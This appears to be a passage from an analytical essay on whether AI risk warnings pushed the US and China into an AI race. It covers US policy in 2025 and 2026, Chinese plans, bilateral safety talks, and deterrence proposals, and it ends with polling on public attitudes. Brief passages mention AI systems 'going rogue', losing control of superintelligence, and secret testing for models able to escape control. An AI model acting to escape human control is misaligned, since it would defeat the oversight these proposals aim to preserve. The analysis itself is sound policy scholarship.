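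In May 2025 Vance told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that he had read the paper. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI became too dangerous. Vance answered that he did not know, because China might not also pause, and then Americans could "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

Vice President Vance said he had read "AI 2027," which is stronger evidence that a warning reached the government than critics have that Aschenbrenner's essay reached the congressional commission. The paper's message also reached him together with its warning about losing control. His answer resembles the reasoning of a state in the middle range of the invented example, which holds back or races depending on what it expects its rival to do. But "AI 2027" warns against racing, and when Douthat asked about a pause, Vance raised the danger of losing to China. There is no sign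 that the paper changed a decision. Vance had dismissed worries about safety in Paris two months before it appeared, and the Action Plan that followed it measured victory by the size of an ecosystem.

The commission's call for a Manhattan Project also had supporters in the administration. Jacob Helberg, the commissioner who said China was racing towards AGI, became an under secretary of state. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, called the AI race a second Manhattan Project. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme at Wright's department. His order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), begins by referring to a "race for global technology dominance" and compares the programme to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition.

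The Genesis Mission resembles the commission's proposal mostly in name. It connects the government's supercomputers and scientific data so that researchers can train AI on them and use it to speed up discoveries in fields such as energy and materials. It is not a crash programme to build AGI. American officials have compared efforts such as cancer research and energy independence to the Manhattan Project for decades, so the comparison is poor evidence that they were listening to the commission or to Aschenbrenner.

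Congress did plan for AGI by name. The defence act for 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI. The committee must consider how AGI might develop, what adversaries are doing to get it, and how the armed forces could adopt such systems and keep them under human control. Its report is due in January 2027. This shows that some legislators thought AGI likely enough to prepare for, but a committee is a small commitment, and armies plan for many events that they do not expect.

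Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered it to put AI into a range of military systems. Arbel and Tokson quote the order, in which he wrote that "speed wins". He told his department that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", borrowing a term from AI risk thinkers to reject their advice. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, this is a team choosing less safety. But Hegseth wanted to put existing AI to military use faster than China, which does not require a belief in superintelligence.

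### The oversight order of 2026

In the spring of 2026 a new model made the administration's hostility to oversight harder to maintain. Anthropic's Claude Mythos was so good at finding weaknesses in software that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chairman of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called an urgent meeting with the heads of Wall Street banks in April. The White House then prepared an order allowing the government to examine the most powerful models before release. Trump called off the signing on 21 May, hours before the ceremony.

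Trump cited the race as his reason for postponing the executive order on AI. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and everyone else, and that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*). He added that the order "could have been a blocker" (Mitchell, 2026, *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*). Others explained the delay differently. Some anonymous sources told Nextgov that several chief executives had been unable to attend the signing (*White House postpones signing of AI executive order*, 2026). Serena Booth, a computer scientist who had advised a Senate committee, saw a struggle between factions in the administration.

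Twelve days later Trump signed an order after all. In *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, Lennett (2026) calls the May draft "nearly identical" to it. If so, the race argument delayed the order by less than two weeks and changed little in it, so it is hard to believe that Trump saw a serious threat to the American lead. The race may have had more influence earlier. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that one draft included a request for 90 days of access to new models, which the final version cut to about a month.

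The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets up a secret test of how well models can attack and defend computers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Nothing in the order may be used to create a compulsory licence. It promises to enhance America's "global AI dominance" and does not mention AGI.

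*Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) treats the order as a major change, and it was one for an administration that had begun by revoking Biden's reporting rules. But officials acted because they feared that criminals or foreign spies would use such a model to break into a bank. That danger would exist even if the United States were years ahead of China or nobody ever built AGI. The administration had become somewhat more cautious about AI without adopting the AI risk thinkers' forecast, much as it had become keen on a race without accepting that forecast.

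The argument inside the administration continued over the summer. In August officials circulated a draft order for a body through which the leading AI companies would regulate themselves, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) reports that the White House was also considering a ban on Chinese open models, which anyone can download and run. A ban makes some sense in a diffusion race as a way to protect the home market, but Nvidia, whose chips can run Chinese models as well as American ones, objected.

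### "Whoever wins AI wins"

On 13 September, a day after Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, reporters asked Trump about the call at his golf resort in Ireland. He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that there could be guardrails, but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he also thought winning would help to deal with the risks. Rendall and colleagues record that he soon repeated the slogan in capital letters.

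Taken literally, "whoever wins AI wins" is close to a claim of decisive strategic advantage, but it could also mean only that AI is important. Trump did not say what the winner would win, and when he defended the US lead in May, he talked about jobs. He had also approved the sale of H200 chips to China nine months before he said this. The slogan shows how easily people can keep using the language of decisive advantage after dropping the reasoning behind it.

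Trump's remark about risks echoes Aschenbrenner and Amodei, who had both argued that a country with a comfortable lead would have room to be careful. Trump kept the link between winning and safety, but he did not propose using any of the lead to slow down, and he did not seem to think there was much to be careful about. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he and his allies considered the companies' worries overblown or self-serving. In the terms of the invented example, he believed in the prize but left out most of the danger, a combination that favours racing.

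Sacks replied that if the chief executives were afraid of superintelligence, the easiest solution was for them to "agree not to build it". That is a fair point about the companies' responsibility, but an agreement among American companies would not restrain Chinese ones, and the administration had refused to slow the American companies down because of the danger of falling behind China.

On 29 September, Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The administration also reached an Accord on Super Intelligence with six leading developers. Vance praised the policy of working with companies rather than regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The new name covers AI in general, including systems that nobody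 would call superintelligent. Counts of how often American officials mention superintelligence will therefore rise sharply in the autumn of 2026, but most of those mentions will just mean AI.

Days later, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force", which has no legal authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. Its other leaders include Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who came from Silicon Valley and runs the government's personnel office. Vance and Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton may let the companies set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*), so the idea that had stalled in August was under consideration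 again.

Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that the White House had come to see AI as more of a security problem, but it does not show that AGI had returned as the reason for the race. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes a group divided much as before. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had been quietly encouraging some oversight, while Michael, like Sacks outside the group, worried that rules would slow the companies down or reduce competition. By October, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each put a leading model through the voluntary reviews. Kupor told Curi that people had different views, but that there was "no daylight" between the president and anyone else on the view that "we need to win."

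The force has 120 days to make its recommendations, so they are due in about February 2027. Officials could still conclude that AI will soon be dangerous or decisive enough to justify drastic action. Their public actions up to December 2026 fit a simpler account, in which better models made them more worried about hackers but no less keen to beat China.

### Three proposals in Congress

Congress did not act in September either, though some House Democrats wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Johnson accepted the need for "some guardrails", as long as they did not make the country lose its edge over China. The Democratic leader in the House, Hakeem Jeffries, called for decisive action to slow the pace, but neither he nor Johnson offered details.

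By 4 December members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate AI, which Transformer compared that day in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, although the companies and Trump had wanted Congress to do so. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

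The third, the SAFE AI Act, is still a draft and has one Republican backer. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to other people. It would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

A limit of this kind is hard to explain by worry about fraud or job losses. It makes most sense as a response to the fear that AI could improve too quickly for anyone to control, so the AI risk thinkers' full warning does seem to have reached legislators here. Amodei had asked for a speed limit that autumn and may have influenced the draft, although similar wording would not prove it. None of the proposals is law. The president called off his own voluntary order because it might slow the country down, so he would probably be reluctant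 to sign a compulsory one.

### How much the earlier warnings contributed

Trump administration officials could describe AI as a race in 2025 and 2026 without believing that it would give the winner a decisive advantage. Sacks and Krishnan rejected that premise, the Action Plan defined winning without it, and the chip sales contradicted it. Officials still used the race to justify loosening federal rules, attacking state laws, speeding up the military's adoption of AI and postponing their own oversight order. Warnings about decisive advantage therefore don't explain most of what this administration did, whether or not they explain what governments did in earlier years.

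A weaker version of the claim is harder to dismiss. Transformer argues that the Trump administration inherited the race from the Biden administration and gave it a new purpose. By 2025, officials no longer had to explain why AI was a contest between two countries, and that idea could outlast whatever belief first made it popular. If fear of AGI helped establish the idea after ChatGPT, AI risk thinkers could have some responsibility for the race, even though its leaders disagreed with them.

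Trump would probably have wanted to beat China at AI even if nobody had ever written about superintelligence, though perhaps with less talk of Manhattan Projects. He signed an order on maintaining American leadership in AI in February 2019, when very few officials had heard of AGI. Phenomenal World traces the wider policy to his first administration's 2017 security strategy, which treated China's economic rise as a military threat. Many of his later advisers also came from the technology companies and investors who had been promoting the race for years.

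Arbel and Tokson argue that race framing can set off a security dilemma that leads to a real race, whatever theory the people using it hold. They warn of this danger but do not show that it has happened. Still, a Chinese official who read in 2025 that the United States was seeking "global dominance" in AI could not easily have known that Sacks was thinking mainly of market share.

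## Whether China responded by racing

American warnings about an AI race can become self-fulfilling only if China acts on them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped trace American talk of a race back to technology companies, argued in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025) that China was not racing to build superintelligence, but that American rhetoric could lead it to start.

### What Ó hÉigeartaigh calls a fiction

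Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that the United States and China compete over AI, but he objects to the stronger claim, quoted from the essay by Rendall and colleagues, that China is in a race with the United States to reach superintelligence and "translate this to lasting geopolitical dominance". He concludes that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In a passage that Amadori and colleagues reproduce, he points out that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. He found that nearly everyone who describes AI in these terms is in the West, and that people in China mostly talk about AI differently.

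He thinks the story is dangerous because anyone who believes AI is too powerful for a rival to possess has a reason to hurry and cut corners. Some officials will push their country to reach AGI first. Others will consider superintelligence a fantasy but will support "at least some of the same actions" because they don't want to fall behind in an important technology. David Sacks and the Trump administration's Action Plan fit the second description well.

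Ó hÉigeartaigh also worries about governments disagreeing over the stakes, and asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if leaders had held vastly different ideas of what the weapons could do. In the invented two-state example, though, a large enough disagreement prevents a race, because the skeptical government does not follow the convinced one.

The most important evidence for judging the claim is what the Chinese government has planned, paid for and built. Knowing who spread the claim cannot settle whether it is true.

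### Plans, money and computing power

The AI+ Initiative is China's most comprehensive plan for AI. According to Transformer, it does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Like the Internet+ initiative of 2015, it is mainly about getting industries to use a new technology, and its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and deal with demographic problems.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, commits China to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer considers this cautious wording a sign that the government has not settled on an approach. The Chinese term for AGI also translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so the commitment may be weaker than it seems in English.

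Other official statements treat AI as an economic tool. In the *People's Daily*, China's main economic planning body compared it to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Eric Schmidt's commission had also compared AI to electricity. According to the official account of an April 2025 Politburo study session, cited by Abiri, Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's top leaders to be self-reliant, to concentrate on applications and to develop AI in an "orderly" way. If Xi had thought a few months might decide who ruled the world, he would probably have stressed speed, although slogans of this kind are limited evidence of what he believes.

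The state's handling of computing power is better evidence. Transformer reports no concerted effort to centralise China's computing power, a step it considers necessary for any serious state-led attempt at AGI. This is strong evidence against a Chinese Manhattan Project, but weaker evidence against a race in general, because the American government has not centralised computing power either. American companies are building AGI in their own data centres, and Chinese companies could try to do the same.

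Chinese developers have much less money than American ones. Zhipu, one of the best-known, raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because it sets a start-up against the best-known American laboratory and leaves out Alibaba, a huge company that can pay for its own research. But Kyle Chan of Brookings describes the same difference across the industry. He says American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres to create AGI, while Chinese developers are "racing along other axes of progress", such as efficiency and adoption.

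State money makes the gap harder to measure. Amadori and colleagues cite a Chinese announcement of one trillion yuan, about $140 billion, for AI and robotics as one sign that the superpowers' governments are becoming interested in AI. That sum is unrelated to the trillion yuan in the 2017 plan, which was a target for the size of the AI industry. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on national AI policies, repeats a caution from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that private investment figures are not directly comparable with state-backed finance. It also notes that China accounts for a large share of industrial robot installations, which fits a government that wants AI in its factories.

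China does seem to be in a diffusion race. Asia Times (2026) reports that it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. The Trump administration measures success in much the same way, so the two governments are competing for customers and influence even if neither is racing to build AGI. Asia Times also reports that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand in the "global AI race". By then, people in China were also describing AI as a race, though not necessarily one to superintelligence.

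### Chinese companies that want AGI

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In October 2025 NBC News reported that China was starting to talk about superintelligence and that some Americans were taking notice. Rendall and colleagues cite that report as evidence against their own view that China does not obviously talk like a country trying to get there first.

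American alarm about such statements depends on treating Chinese executives as spokesmen for the state. Transformer describes the ambitions of company leaders, and it found nothing similar in the AI+ Initiative. Chinese companies need the government's tolerance, so their aims still matter. But the Trump administration has shown that a government can let its companies pursue AGI without thinking that the first to build it will dominate the world.

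Chinese researchers also disagree about what AGI is. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, doubts that companies can reach it by training ever larger language models. He and Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, believe that true AGI must have a body and be able to act in the physical world. If they are right, a country with many robots and factories might be well placed to build it without matching America's data centres.

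Kwan Yee Ng, who works on international AI governance at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, gives a more practical reason for China's approach. Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so betting everything on larger models would make little sense. She thinks spreading AI through industry suits China's strengths. Her explanation is convincing but not entirely reassuring, because if China is holding back partly for lack of chips, it may stop doing so once it has them.

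Amadori and colleagues mention reports that Chinese AI leaders have been warned not to travel to the United States, in case Americans pressed them for confidential information or detained them as bargaining chips. Whoever issued the warnings evidently thought these people knew something valuable. But engineers in many industries have valuable knowledge, and someone could fear their detention without believing in superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded nuclear weapons. Chinese companies let anyone download many of their best models.

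### Words, chips and American progress

China has reacted to American statements about AI, to the restrictions on chips and to American progress in AI. The charge that AI risk thinkers helped push governments into a race depends mostly on China's reaction to the statements.

The most direct evidence of how American rhetoric affected the debate in China comes from Samm Sacks, a China specialist at New America. She was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference in July 2025 when the Trump administration published its Action Plan, which begins by announcing a race for "global dominance". At one meeting, a Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Transformer reported the story from Sacks's account and does not name the participant.

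This is one remark, and someone speaking to a foreign visitor may prefer to blame foreigners for a lost argument at home. Still, American rhetoric could plausibly do harm in this way, by making it harder for anyone in China to recommend caution, even if it does not persuade Chinese leaders to start a crash programme. But the participant did not describe a decision to speed up, and the line came from an administration whose leading AI officials had dismissed AGI.

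Howard Lutnick's "addicted" remark had a clearer effect, turning Chinese officials against Nvidia's H20 chip, but they were reacting to an insult and the prospect of dependence. Neither case involved a claim that the first to build superintelligence would dominate. The DeepSeek researcher who especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI is a closer example of the mechanism critics describe, but he was speaking for himself.

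The evidence about export controls is better. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how the controls made AI development in China more expensive and less certain, and how Chinese developers adapted. They used chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules, built models that needed less computing power and improved their software. Asia Times reports a consensus in China that further restrictions will only push companies towards self-sufficiency.

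Chinese commentators have an interest in telling Americans that the controls will backfire, but Chinese companies have changed how they work, and the government has kept investing in domestic chips. These changes meet two of the conditions for the fifth link in the charge, because they followed an American decision and people in China attribute them to it. It is less clear how much of this China would have done anyway, since the state had been funding its chip industry for years. A country that has lost access to foreign chips also has good reason to make its own, whether or not it wants AGI.

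American progress seems to have mattered as well. *The US factor in Chinese perceptions of militarized AI* finds that American success in AI became a primary source of anxiety among Chinese strategists and sped up ambitious plans. The strategists admired American AI and talked more about catching up than about overtaking. They could see what American companies and the American military were doing, so they didn't need to hear Americans call AI a race to reach this view.

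However, the same study complicates this explanation by finding that the Chinese military treats the United States as a role model for ideas and policies as well as a benchmark for technology. If American strategists came to believe that AI would be decisive, their Chinese counterparts might adopt the belief along with the technology. So far, the Chinese plans and official statements give little sign that they have.

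AI risk thinkers may still be partly responsible for the other two influences. People from institutions with AI risk funding helped shape the chip controls, and Landau-Taylor argues that the movement inspired the companies responsible for much of the progress. In both cases China was reacting to American actions, so it would have reacted in much the same way if nobody in Beijing had ever read a warning about superintelligence.

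### The talks of 2026

In 2026 the United States and China began official talks on AI safety. They would have little to say to each other about it if they were in a race that neither could leave.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the first American president to do so in nine years. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai said the meeting had moved AI into a "more pragmatic framework" for talks, and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* was more doubtful about what the new channels would achieve.

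American and Chinese economic officials met in New York on 20 September and discussed a way to raise concerns about AI with each other, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). China's state news agency described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive" (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)). Xi was in Washington later that week, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

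Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Trump and Xi also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The phrase is therefore no better a guide to Chinese aims than to American ones.

In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would use the dialogue to share ways of testing advanced models before release and to warn each other directly about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither country promised to slow down. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant to add guardrails at the September summit because he wanted to preserve the American lead. As late as 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after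 a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Biden and Xi's 2024 agreement had covered only nuclear weapons. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology. Xi's position would make sense if China wanted to avoid a race, but also if it was behind and wanted the United States to slow down.

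Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Analysts expected the restrictions to test a fragile détente, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. In early December, the dialogue was continuing, the chip dispute was unresolved, and Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in the middle of the month.

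The talks are moderately good evidence that the two countries are not locked into a race. In the middle range of the invented example, a reliable way to exchange information could keep both states from racing. But countries can talk about safety and race at the same time. Rendall and colleagues note that during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Both countries kept building the weapons. Nothing the American and Chinese governments agreed in 2026 limits how powerful their AI can become.

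### Whether China could be racing quietly

In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues concluded that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They found that neither its statements nor its behaviour resembled an attempt to get there before the United States. They also doubted that the United States had consistently behaved like a country in a race, since it had repeatedly loosened its chip controls. The November restrictions weaken that point a little. They warned that Beijing might still feel compelled to race if the American narrative of a race became widely accepted.

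They rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh's essay, so their conclusion is not independent of his. Two of the three, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, had also written in 2025 that they did not think a race to AGI was under way. The three qualify their judgement of China's behaviour with the words "at any rate in public".

The best argument that China is racing starts from that limit. A government that was behind in chips would gain nothing by announcing that it wanted superintelligence first, since this would alarm the Americans and invite more restrictions. It would be better off building its own chip industry, talking about factories and economic growth, and letting its companies stay close behind while American investors paid for the expensive discoveries. When it had enough chips, it could speed up. Much of what China is doing fits this description. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think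 tank, describes Chinese laboratories as "doggedly in pursuit" of American ones, and says they should be well placed to follow closely if the Americans reach superintelligence.

However, following closely makes sense only if coming second is tolerable. The Lowy Institute's author doubts that anyone will gain a decisive strategic advantage, but recognises that an immediately decisive one would be an exception. A Chinese government that expected the first superintelligence to give its owner an immediate, decisive advantage could not safely plan to arrive a few months later. If China is quietly racing by following closely, it has probably not accepted the claim that AI risk thinkers are accused of spreading.

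China's chip purchases are also evidence against a secret sprint to AGI. Bessent said in November that there had been "a paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip it could buy under licence, while it tried to build its own. He thought China was probably many years behind. A Chinese government that expected AGI to be decisive within a few years would have bought as many H200s as it could. Instead, it seems to have accepted weaker computing power now so that it can be independent of foreign chips later.

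Bessent had a reason to play down the sales, because his administration had approved them. Chinese companies could also rent powerful chips abroad, at least until the November restrictions, so low orders do not prove that they had little computing power. A rush of orders, or a government effort to pool the country's chips, would be much better evidence of a race than more speeches by executives about superintelligence.

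## Later warnings meant to avoid a race

Rendall and colleagues fear that American talk of a race could still push Beijing into one. If they are right, people who expect AI to give a decisive advantage face a dilemma, because they can hardly warn their own government about superintelligence without also telling it about that advantage. Since 2025, several of them have tried to describe the advantage while giving officials a reason not to pursue it.

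### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, start from much the same premise as Aschenbrenner. Hendrycks works on AI risk, while Schmidt had chaired the national security commission on AI and Wang had been promoting the race in Washington. They think that if only one country had superintelligence, it could overwhelm the others much as the Spanish conquerors overwhelmed the Aztecs. It could overturn the nuclear balance and leave its rivals at its mercy, a decisive strategic advantage that they call a "strategic monopoly".

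Hendrycks and colleagues then argue that no country could safely pursue a decisive advantage. A rival approaching superintelligence threatens a state's survival whether the rival keeps control of the system or loses it, so the threatened state, they say, will sabotage the project first. It could begin by spying, then use insiders or hackers to spoil a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. If that failed, it could openly attack cooling systems and power plants with cyberweapons, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it already describes relations between the AI superpowers. To keep it stable, they want governments to make clear what each step would mean, build large data centres far from cities, leave them unfortified and accept some inspection.

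*Superintelligence Strategy* says that if people let AI systems take over AI research at full speed, even with the best safeguards now available, losing control is "highly likely and the default". It also rejects the congressional commission's Manhattan Project, arguing that China would not sit and wait for it to succeed. The project it describes, a desert compound built to win a strategic monopoly, is closer to the state-led project Aschenbrenner expected than to the contracts for private companies that the commission proposed.

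The threat of sabotage changes the payoffs in the invented example with two states. Suppose both states put *d* at 0.5, and a state that holds back can try to sabotage one that races. A 20% chance of success wipes out the gain from racing alone, because it cuts the expected prize from 10 to 8, which is what racing costs. But if the rival is already racing, relying on sabotage is better than joining the race only if sabotage works more than 80% of the time. So the threat may stop a race from starting, but sabotage would have to be very reliable to end one, and this ignores the risk that it leads to war.

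The deterrent also depends on governments believing that superintelligence would be decisive. Hendrycks and colleagues write that states need only recognise their situation, but a government without that belief has little reason to risk a war over another country's data centre. The Chinese government has given few signs of holding it. Someone would have to persuade it, and it might then prefer to race.

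American policy in 2025 did not follow the paper. Hendrycks and colleagues criticise a hands-off approach whose supporters would sell AI chips even to adversaries, and by December Trump was ready to allow sales of the H200 chip to China. Under the heading of competitiveness, they also recommend making chips at home and putting AI into weapons. The administration wanted to do both, but it had other reasons for them. These decisions do not show which officials read the paper or what they privately thought of it.

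### Alerting the government and preparing a deal

The AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", prefers a deal with China to a stand-off. A guest author, Nick Marsh, wrote its recommendations, and most of its staff tentatively agreed with him. He thinks good policy has to begin with officials understanding what the AI companies are trying to build.

Marsh compares several possible futures. In the best, the United States and China agree to slow down, and each can check that the other is complying. Failing that, the American government might take charge alone, build a lead of at least a year and use it to make AI safe, sabotaging Chinese projects if necessary. Otherwise the companies stay in charge, with a front-runner that may or may not care about safety. Marsh thinks the last outcome is the most likely and an agreement the least likely.

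Marsh calls a race led by the American government "pretty terrible" compared with an agreement. The United States might try to use a decisive strategic advantage to impose its will on the world, and China might see this coming and escalate, perhaps to a world war. Marsh still prefers such a race to leaving the companies alone, because he thinks at least one of them would almost certainly rush into building a superintelligence that nobody controls. Critics say AI risk thinkers stumbled into encouraging a race between governments, but Marsh had considered that outcome and ranked it second best.

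His proposals are meant to make the agreement more likely. Congress would set up a two-year joint committee on AGI with the power to summon company leaders and hear secret evidence. The government would keep a register of advanced chips and develop equipment that lets a data centre run approved models but not train new ones. A first deal with China could require only that both countries be open about their progress and let each other check their largest data centres. Marsh wants to start soon because checking will become harder as China makes more of its own chips.

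He is much less sure about measures that would strengthen America's position if talks failed. Export controls might make China more eager to bargain, but they might also make Washington less eager and worsen the security dilemma. People at the AI Futures Project disagree about the controls.

Marsh's plan depends on officials learning that controlling AI may be hard and that racing and cooperating each have serious problems, as well as that AI will be powerful. Vance had read "AI 2027", which makes many of these points, but still answered a question about pausing by talking about China.

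The talks of autumn 2026 produced a little of what Marsh wanted, a channel for warnings but no inspections. Before the September meeting, the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, had also urged both governments to discuss losing control of AI, citing recent incidents of AI systems going rogue. Officials could have been responding to any of these appeals, or just to the incidents.

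### Two races in one speech

In *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (2025), Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, told an audience of technologists and policymakers that the United States was in two races. He said it had to dominate the first, against China for economic and military supremacy. The second was humanity's race to superintelligence, "against our own creations". He thought treating them as the same race "invites catastrophe".

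He said the race to AGI could not be won, "only survived", and proposed a programme with three parts. To "protect" the country, he would tighten export controls, end research partnerships with Chinese institutions linked to the army, guard AI projects against attack, and spend as much on making AI controllable as the Manhattan Project spent on the bomb. To "promote" American power, he would get AI to soldiers faster and sell American AI around the world. To "prepare", he would have the government test models in secret for signs that they could escape control, watch for foreign AGI programmes, consider nationalising the companies, and seek a "grand bargain" with China.

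Dominating one race while stopping the other would be difficult because the same chips and data centres serve both. Chinese leaders would see an American build-up and have to trust that it was only for the first race. Beall's advice also conflicts with that of Hendrycks and colleagues, who want data centres to remain vulnerable to deter bids for dominance, whereas Beall wants missile defences and plans for repelling raids. He also called talk of bombing data centres irresponsible and said it was catching on in capitals around the world.

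A busy official could easily take away the warning and miss the proposed bargain. The short summary published with the speech mentions the bargain only as "China diplomacy", in brackets, and ends with a warning that America may lose its leadership in AGI to authoritarian control.

Beall gives some evidence of how officials responded to such warnings. He had spoken to members of Congress and to officials from the Biden and Trump administrations, and many of them said it was too late to stop the race. The Action Plan, published two months after the speech, included much of what Beall wanted to promote. That is weak evidence of his influence, because he was partly recommending more of what the administration already did, such as its AI agreement with the United Arab Emirates. His treaty would have required a change of policy, and by December 2026 the two governments had not agreed to limit AI's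 capabilities.

### How wording affects the public

In June 2018, researchers at Bostrom's institute in Oxford tested messages about an AI arms race on 2,000 American adults. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe describe the experiment in the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. The researchers told everyone that leading analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some participants then read one of three short articles, chosen at random. One quoted a national security official who wanted America to invest heavily to stay ahead, another quoted Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war, and the third quoted Stephen Hawking on the same risk and on using AI for the good of all.

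Neither the appeal to stay ahead nor Hawking's appeal to common humanity had much effect. Musk's warning led to a 27% drop in agreement that America should invest more in military AI. On average, people weakly supported both military investment and cooperation with China, and many did not think one ruled out the other. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that anyone who wants to explain the danger of an arms race has to spell out the trade-off between the two.

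The experiment is poor evidence about race framing itself, because even the people who read no article had been told that a race was beginning. It is also unclear why Musk's warning worked and Hawking's did not, since both were about war. The speaker may explain the difference.

A poll by America's New Majority Project, from mid-2024 or earlier, found a larger effect in the opposite direction. At first, 66% of respondents wanted policies that limit rapid AI development, and 19% wanted policies that allow it. After the pollsters raised the prospect of China leading the world in AI, support for limits fell to 50% but still exceeded support for allowing rapid development, which rose to 33%. However, the pollsters asked the same people twice and presented an argument for one side in between, so some respondents may have changed their answers because they sensed what the pollsters wanted.

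More recent polls found similar views. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz reports that most of the 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter rules, even if the United States might lose its lead as a result. The same firm had found much the same a year earlier, when most voters also wanted to keep the lead and slow China down. In *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, Jones (2026) reports a March 2026 poll in which rules for AI were more popular than the view that America must lead China in technology. The poll was for a coalition of artists' groups that wants such rules and so had an interest in the result. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of Republicans but only 34% of Democrats called it important for America to be the leader in AI.

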